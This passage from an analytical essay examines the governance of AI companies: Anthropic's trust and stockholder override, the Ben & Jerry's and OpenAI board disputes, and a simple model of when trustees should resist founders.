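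Performance pay can't easily hold the trustees accountable, because nobody can measure the long-term benefit of humanity well enough to base a bonus on it. The trustees could therefore make serious mistakes for years without facing any consequences. They might block a policy revision that would have made the models safer, or become preoccupied with a cause that has little to do with AI. One-year terms help only if the other trustees notice the mistake and aren't making it themselves.

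The override is a very broad remedy because it lets a large enough group of voters remove the trustees for any reason, including for making a correct decision that cost the company money. A narrower rule could let a court or an independent panel remove a trustee for misconduct or incapacity. That rule wouldn't help against honest trustees with bad judgment, who are probably the more likely problem.

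The designers had a further reason for the override. Morley and colleagues described the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment", and it seems sensible to be able to stop an experiment. But experimenters normally decide beforehand what would count as failure, and they try not to let anyone with a stake in the result judge whether it has failed. Anthropic's override specifies who must agree to end the experiment but sets no criteria for failure.

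### The case against an override

The people who can remove the check may be those who would gain most from removing it. The threat of removal alone may be enough to deter the guardians, as AI Lab Watch argued in 2024. Fried and Reiter accept that it deters them but count this as an advantage. They expect the Trust's directors to avoid "crossing the line", by which they mean pursuing the mission in ways that a supermajority of stockholders strongly opposes. Fried told Gioino that the guardians can push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far".

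This limit depends on how strongly stockholders object, not directly on safety. Insisting on an essential precaution would exceed the limit if stockholders strongly opposed it, while insisting on a foolish one would not if they didn't mind it. Fried and Reiter concede part of this when they write that the override makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

They reply that stockholders would probably not strongly oppose the Trust when humanity was actually at risk, and that even hostile stockholders might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. If so, an override would be likely only when the trustees were behaving unreasonably and few people would object to their removal.

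Overriding the Trust would damage Anthropic's reputation, probably more so now that the company is listed. A listed company almost certainly has to disclose a change that takes control of its board away from the current holder, so Anthropic could hardly override the Trust without customers, regulators and its own staff hearing of it.

But the reply works only if people can tell when humanity is at risk. They may agree once something has gone wrong, but a dispute over the scaling policy would happen earlier, and probably over something like the definition of a "sophisticated" insider. The public couldn't easily judge who was being unreasonable, and the company would have far more staff than the trustees to explain its side. But few stockholders would risk a scandal over a minor point. The risk of scandal therefore protects the trustees quite well in small disputes and obvious emergencies,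 but less well in disputes that are both important and hard to follow.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one company do society much good, because competitors without guardians will do whatever that company declines to do. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. If the argument is right, losing the Trust would matter less. It is much weaker when Anthropic is clearly ahead, because no competitor could immediately offer what Anthropic held back.

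### How founder control changes both cases

Fried and Reiter wrote before the public knew about the founders' controlling share. They noted that founders willing to sacrifice some profit could make an override harder for other investors, but presumed that a stock listing would dilute this protection. The listing did the opposite, because new stock can't dilute the Class F share.

The case for the override as a protection for investors is weaker because the founders own only about a tenth of the company, yet the other owners can't remove the trustees unless a majority of the founders agrees. Investors who think the Trust is wasting their money can sell their shares or try a difficult lawsuit. Stockholders can still use the override to correct trustees' mistakes, and the founders understand AI far better than most stockholders do. Because the founders plan to give away most of their stock,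 they also have less reason than an investment fund to remove a check just to make money.

The case against the override also shifts, from the fear that Wall Street will end the Trust toward the fear that the founders will. One founder is the chief executive, who has to propose any weakening of the policy. Founders can have motives other than money, such as a sincere belief that the world is safer if Anthropic stays at the frontier. That belief could be wrong, and the trustees are supposed to guard against such mistakes as well as greed.

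Even when the Trust had a full majority in the spring of 2026, one of its four votes may have belonged to a co-founder, Daniela Amodei, who was also the company's president. Fried and Reiter list her, not Chris Liddell, among the four directors in the Trust's seats that April, which supports Kingston's count. By October, loops listed her in one of the common stockholders' seats.

### Ben & Jerry's

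Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and Bosch also have unusual owners, but no outside investors for them to conflict with. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are a small sample, but both show what happens when guardians and investors come into open conflict.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the company an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could ask for one of them to be removed. They were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

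The arrangement worked without open conflict for about twenty years. The independent board says that it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a Vermont factory and that Unilever backed down. Outsiders learned of this mainly from a lawsuit years later, so guardians can evidently have influence that the public doesn't see at the time.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew the license of the business that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board opposed sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within days, although it had also just published disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business the rights it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, which left the board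 with less power to stop the sales than it had before.

Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever, settled and sued again. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. In late 2025, Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on the independent directors' terms, which disqualified the chair and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. The former directors challenged these changes in court in early 2026.

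Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can harm both investors and their own mission. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, so he isn't a complete outsider. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It blames a structure that left the mission exposed to an unchecked parent company, and argues that such parents should owe their subsidiaries fiduciary-like duties.

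Each reading fits part of what happened. The directors started a fight they couldn't win, because Unilever controlled the trademarks, the money and the staff. Unilever had no agreed power to dismiss them, but its successor still got them off the board. So the trustees might not be safe even if Anthropic abolished the override. Management could also work around them by reinterpreting the policy or delaying information.

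An override like Anthropic's would also have made no sense at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever owned the whole company, so it could have met any supermajority requirement alone and dismissed the directors at will. A supermajority requirement protects guardians only if the voters might disagree with each other. The Class F share has brought Anthropic somewhat closer to Ben & Jerry's situation, because four founders can now commit a majority of the general vote.

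### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money and kept it under the nonprofit board's control. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". They had no power to remove the directors.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, accusing him of not being consistently candid. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found a breakdown in trust. Worries about safety apparently also played a part. When the company's chief strategy officer argued that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

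The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed the staff to stay. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. Within days Altman was chief executive again, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Several researchers known for caring about safety later left and started competing companies.

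As at Ben & Jerry's, the directors probably ended up further from their goal, even though nobody had the power to override them. This could be an argument for an override, since a vote with a known threshold is more orderly than a mass resignation, and directors who knew they could lose such a vote might have negotiated first. But they might also have done nothing, which would have been worse if Altman really was a danger.

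The employees' part in this matters especially for Anthropic, where an override probably needs their votes. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 Harvard Law Review note that calls employees with stock "superstakeholders", because they care more about profit than the social mission. That may be too cynical about Anthropic's staff, many of whom presumably joined because of its emphasis on safety. But OpenAI's staff had also joined an organization with a safety mission, and nearly all of them sided with the chief executive.

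#### The agreement with the attorneys general

OpenAI announced a plan in December 2024 that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the nonprofit. In October 2025, the attorneys general accepted a structure that makes the for-profit company a public benefit corporation but leaves the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

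The Foundation appoints every director of the company. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. With two-thirds of their votes, other stockholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

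On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is much better protected than Anthropic's Trust. Anthropic's trustees have no general veto over releases, and its directors must always weigh profit against the mission. More importantly, OpenAI can't easily end its arrangement without facing two public officials who own no stock in the company. No official has a similar role in Anthropic's override, because Anthropic was never a charity.

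The protection for the structure doesn't cover the people in it. All of the company's first directors under the new structure were also Foundation directors, and Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. The Foundation may be very hard to remove, but it won't be much of a check if its directors nearly always agree with management. Fried also thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the agreement made a stock listing difficult.

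Anthropic could adopt the most useful feature without becoming a nonprofit. The trust agreement could require an independent outsider with nothing to gain, such as a retired judge, to confirm that an override was not an attempt to escape a safety rule. The founders and employees could still correct bad trustees, but they would have to explain their reasons to the outsider.

### Tallarita on commitments that cost money

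Roberto Tallarita, another Harvard Law professor, has studied why companies tend to put stockholders first even when they promise otherwise. In work with Lucian Bebchuk, he traced this to who appoints directors and how companies pay them. In 2023 he made a similar argument about OpenAI. He said that because developing AI takes enormous amounts of cash, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive".

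In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Tallarita about Anthropic's filing on November 10. Tallarita discussed the trustees' lack of a financial stake, the public benefit corporation and the unusual classes of stock. They also discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. That is a harder test than lasting through normal times, when safety and profit often align.

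Anthropic's structure deals with only part of the problem he describes. The Trust, rather than investors, appoints most of the directors, but Anthropic describes only the trustees as financially disinterested, not the directors they elect. Anthropic also still needs cash. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the offering. Anthropic will have to earn most of the difference or raise it from investors, and a long delay to a major model would make both harder. Trustees and founders might then agree to weaken the policy without anyone mentioning an override.

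### Trustees against founders

Suppose a competitor has just released a better model, and the founders want to remove the trustees' veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, but the trustees want to keep it. The board is full. All four Class T directors agree with the trustees, and the other three directors support the founders, so the proposal fails by three votes to four.

The founders would probably try something easier before an override. The Responsible Scaling Officer could decide that marginal risk played only a partial role in the next report, and the trustees would then have no veto. The trustees could demand an outside review of that report and complain to the directors, but the new model might be on sale by then. The founders could also wait for a Class T director to resign, or propose a milder version that one of the four might accept.

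If none of this worked, the founders might let the trustees know that they were considering an override. The trustees would then have to decide whether keeping the veto was worth the risk of losing everything. Let B be the value they place on winning this dispute, F the value of all their future influence, and q the chance that resisting leads to a successful override. If they give way, they keep F. If they resist, they gain B with probability 1 − q and lose F with probability q, so they should resist when:

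B / F > q / (1 − q)

| Chance of a successful override | Resist if the dispute is worth at least |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% of all future influence |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

If resisting carried a 10% risk of an override, the trustees would give way on any change worth only 5% of their future influence. The founders could then make ten such changes in turn, and the trustees would lose half of what they were trying to save. But the founders' threat is less believable in a small dispute, because an override would draw just as much public criticism for a much smaller gain. If the risk in such a dispute is really 2%, the trustees should resist all ten changes.

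The calculation also makes caution look better than it is. F has value only if the trustees will eventually use their influence, so trustees who always give way to stay in office have very little to lose by being removed.

If the trustees refused, an override would probably need the employees' votes as well as a majority of the founders. The old policy would stay in force during that process, so here the delay would help the trustees. They could use the time to explain their objections to the employees and perhaps to the public. If the trustees lost, their successors could install a board that approved the weaker policy. If the employees voted no, the veto would stay, but the founders would still have the Responsible Scaling Officer's power to decide when the veto applies.
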